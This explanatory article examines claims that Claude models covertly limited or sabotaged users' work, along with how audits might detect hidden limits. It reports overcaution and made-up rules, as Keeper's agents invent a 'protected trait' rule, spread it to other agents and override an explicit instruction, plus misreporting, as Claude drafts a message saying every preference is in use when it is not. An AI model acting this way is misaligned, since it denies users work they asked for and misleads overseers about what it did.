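Readers found the passage quickly. One quoted it in Hacker News' *System Card* thread 52 minutes after someone posted the document there. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the passage was on page 13, and critics worried that silent limits would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also traces the backlash to the card and says it began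 a few hours after the release.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a different account, in which researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting certain requests to a lesser model. But according to the card, Fable 5 would not switch models for these requests. It did switch models for cybersecurity and biology requests, so Engadget may have confused the two kinds of safeguard. Nobody appears to have published outputs that showed the limits at work, let alone used them to work out the method.

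An audit with ordinary questions would probably have missed the limits. If 0.03% of requests are affected, an auditor needs to send about 10,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and a single weak answer among 10,000 looks like an ordinary mistake. The rate would have been much higher for the people the limits targeted. If all the affected requests came from organisations that sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits affected 30% of those organisations' requests. If those organisations were heavy users that sent 1% of the traffic, the limits affected 3% of their requests.

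A better audit would have compared the quality of answers to paired questions, such as how to speed up the training of a language model across thousands of chips and how to speed up a weather simulation on the same chips. Fable 5 might be worse at one of the two subjects even without the limits, so the auditor would also have needed a reference model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected partners, had the same weights and fewer safeguards. A partner could have used it as the reference if Anthropic hadn't applied the same limits to it, but the card is unclear on whether it did.

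Even a clear gap in quality would have been weak evidence of its cause. A steering vector for bridges makes the model write about bridges, which an auditor can recognise, but a general loss of ability introduces no such subject. According to the card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. These could be signs of steering, since strong steering can make answers break down in this way, but a badly trained adapter presumably can too. The launched version didn't increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model, so users probably couldn't have relied on this sign.

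Anthropic backed down on 10 June, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Under the replacement policy (Anthropic, 2026), the apps pass such requests to the latest Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks them by default and returns a category for the refusal.

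Harmless questions can still trigger the new safeguards, but users can see when this happens. That week, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and knew immediately that the question had triggered a downgrade. Under the original policy on AI development, someone who asked an equally harmless question would have received a poor answer and no explanation.

### Side-by-side results

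In late November developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that on the night of 26 November, a developer known as Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, posted results from two training projects. A model that Claude had helped to build still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. Astropulse said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, built something other than what it described, and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

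If the account is accurate, Claude did the job badly, but one pair of projects isn't enough to tell why. Claude might have made an ordinary mistake early and built on it, or Neon might be better at this task. Edwin Arbus, who answered for Anthropic, also objected that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", so Neon may have had Claude's failed attempt to learn from. Arbus asked for the session IDs, which would presumably let Anthropic look up what its servers had done. On 28 November Astropulse was still collecting the material.

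An outsider could test this more carefully by giving Claude the same programming job many times, describing it as work on a language model in half of the sessions and as work on something else in the rest. A consistent gap in quality would show that the described purpose affected the work. This would be much better evidence than comparing two projects by two different models, though it still wouldn't distinguish training from a hidden prompt or steering that applied only to AI research.

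### The logs from Keeper

Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, posted the most detailed evidence. He had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences on skin tone and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimated IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline that an engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history, and that Neon had summarised.

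| Date | What happened, according to Kozloski |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference on looks, including skin tone. |
| 20 October | Keeper's machine-learning lead says to keep them all unless they reduce accuracy, and Claude agrees. Within about 90 minutes, one helper agent shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another adds skin tone. |
| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences will stay. Its review agent says that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them. |
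| 19 November | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in use. Eleven minutes later it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences on looks. |
| 20 November | A different agent applies the rule to a new task. |

Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, other traits disappeared along with skin tone. For example, a member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well. The same rule discarded preferences about features that the matching model didn't track, such as freckles, so at least some of the losses seem to have come from an overly broad filter.

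If the timeline is accurate, Claude broke an explicit instruction and later told the lead the opposite of what the code did. It is less clear whether Claude hid the change. A commentator known as Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences". One line of the summary submitted with the code also mentioned the change. Kozloski replied that only a bot had read every line of the code, at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

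Judging by the logs, the rule seems to have spread through the agents' inputs. After the first helper agent wrote "protected trait", other agents could read the phrase and follow it, as an unmodified model might well do. The first use of the label still needs explaining. Claude may have learned in ordinary training to be wary of sorting people by race, but a hidden instruction or a steering vector could have had the same effect.

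Keeper could restore the project to its state just before that label appeared and rerun the step many times, much as *DriftGuard* does with AI agents' memories. If the label appeared in most runs, it would reflect a stable tendency of the service. If it disappeared when Keeper removed an earlier note, that note probably caused it. Keeper could not learn from either result whether such a tendency came from the weights or from something Anthropic added when it ran the model.

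### Leading questions and confessions

Several accusers relied on audits by another model, and some assumed the answer in their prompts. A developer called Wappy, who was building software to run language models locally, asked Neon to find where Claude had "put up unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Some of its findings can be checked, such as fixed limits on output length that later Claude sessions treated as unchangeable, and graphics processors that were idle 74% to 84% of the time. But the count of 142 depends on Neon's judgement, and Wappy had told Neon what to look for.

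These audits lacked a control. Wappy could have given Neon the same prompt with code written by people, or by Neon, and counted how many changes it labelled "security theater". If that share had also been a third, the count of 142 would not be evidence about Claude in particular.

The mobile game developer Youssof Al Toukhi said that Claude had treated a non-binding draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. He also blamed it for writing 58 such policies into the game. He then posted an audit of the policies, which is something closer to a control. It attributed about 40 of the 58 to AI agents and the rest, nearly a third, to his teammates or to defaults that nobody had built.

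Some users also posted confessions from models. One pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", though it added that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Models' accounts of their own processing are unreliable, and this one was even weaker evidence because Claude was judging a story about another session. Playtech.ro's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, quotes Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, as saying that a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

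### What Anthropic denied and what it acknowledged

Arbus replied on 27 November that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed the complaints to "overcaution", meaning that Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has set itself during long tasks. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had seen the problem in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work, and was preparing a fix for future models. In the meantime, it advised users to ask Claude to review those rules and drop any it no longer needed.

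Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline fairly well, since the rule began in the agents' own notes and was still in use a month later. Users can test this explanation with the suggested workaround. If Claude works normally once the self-made rules are gone from its notes, those notes were probably sustaining the problem. If the same rules return in fresh sessions with no notes, the cause is more likely to be the weights or something Anthropic adds. However, the request to review the rules is itself an instruction that might override a weak steering vector, so users should also try deleting the notes themselves.

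The denial, taken literally, covers only training. Arbus addressed changes at serving time separately, confirming that Anthropic had run hidden safeguards against some AI research for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He called screenshots of the June card outdated, but users kept sharing them, partly because the original was still on Anthropic's site with no note of the revision. The card shows that Anthropic had built hidden limits and been willing to use them. That gives people some reason to suspect it again, but doesn't show that any limits were active in November.

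Playtech.ro reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged using training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development, and that, according to the model's documentation, the limits don't affect ordinary programming. These limits are in the weights and require no change at serving time, so checking the live prompt or searching for steering vectors would miss them. An auditor who could still use Fable 5.1 might detect them by comparing the two versions on AI research and on other programming of similar difficulty. Version 5.2 should do relatively worse on the research.

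The limits on Fable 5.2 can't explain how Keeper's rule began. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, almost three weeks after the helper agents labelled skin tone a protected trait. The code change that introduced the rule lists a different model, Opus 5.5, as its co-author. A dating service's matching rules also have little to do with frontier AI development. The limits could more plausibly explain complaints about research on language models after 9 November, but nobody has shown that they caused any particular failure.

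Anthropic doesn't seem to have published measurements to support its denial. Guillaume Verdon, a critic who posts as Beff Jezos, asked the company for third-party benchmarks or audits showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research. METR's evaluators had been working inside Anthropic since October, but their announced tasks didn't include checking the service that customers use.

### Grok's altered prompts

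In other disputes, the company did identify a cause. In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This gave xAI specific wording to respond to, and an executive confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said the company had removed it.

Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The replies looked much like Golden Gate Claude's, so an observer might reasonably have suspected steering. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A prompt can therefore make a model keep raising one topic in unrelated conversations, at least when the prompt is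 forceful enough.

xAI's records of the prompt settled the matter, as far as the public knows. Grok had also told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject, which turned out to be roughly right, but a steered model might have made up the same explanation. xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts. This doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, though the text that Zheng and colleagues later extracted was very similar to it.

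In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, experiments on the prompt provided stronger evidence of the cause. xAI traced the problem to a code update that was separate from the language model and had been live for 16 hours. It then tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Removing lines and watching the behaviour stop shows which words caused it, whereas records can show only that the prompt changed just before the behaviour did.

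### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic blamed three overlapping infrastructure faults and said it never lowers quality because of demand.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too. One user could therefore have repeated problems while another saw none, so conflicting reports could both be accurate.

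The second fault raised the probability of tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. From outside, this could look like a logit bias or a badly made steering vector. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token from the candidates for the next token. Whether this happened depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

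Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's engineers found the causes by tracing the routing, undoing recent changes and reproducing the compiler bug. Users' reports had shown that something was wrong, but several faults were causing the problems at once, so no single explanation fitted all the reports.

A similar dispute followed in the spring of 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Critics shared a benchmark score that had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks. On the tasks that could be compared directly, performance had changed only modestly.

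The product had changed, though. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the default was now medium effort and that users could enter "/effort high" for longer reasoning. Users could test whether the new default explained the decline by checking whether the higher setting restored the old quality. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that a series of engineering missteps had made Claude Code worse. Its first statements had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The users had been right about the decline, although the benchmark drop they cited was poor evidence for it.
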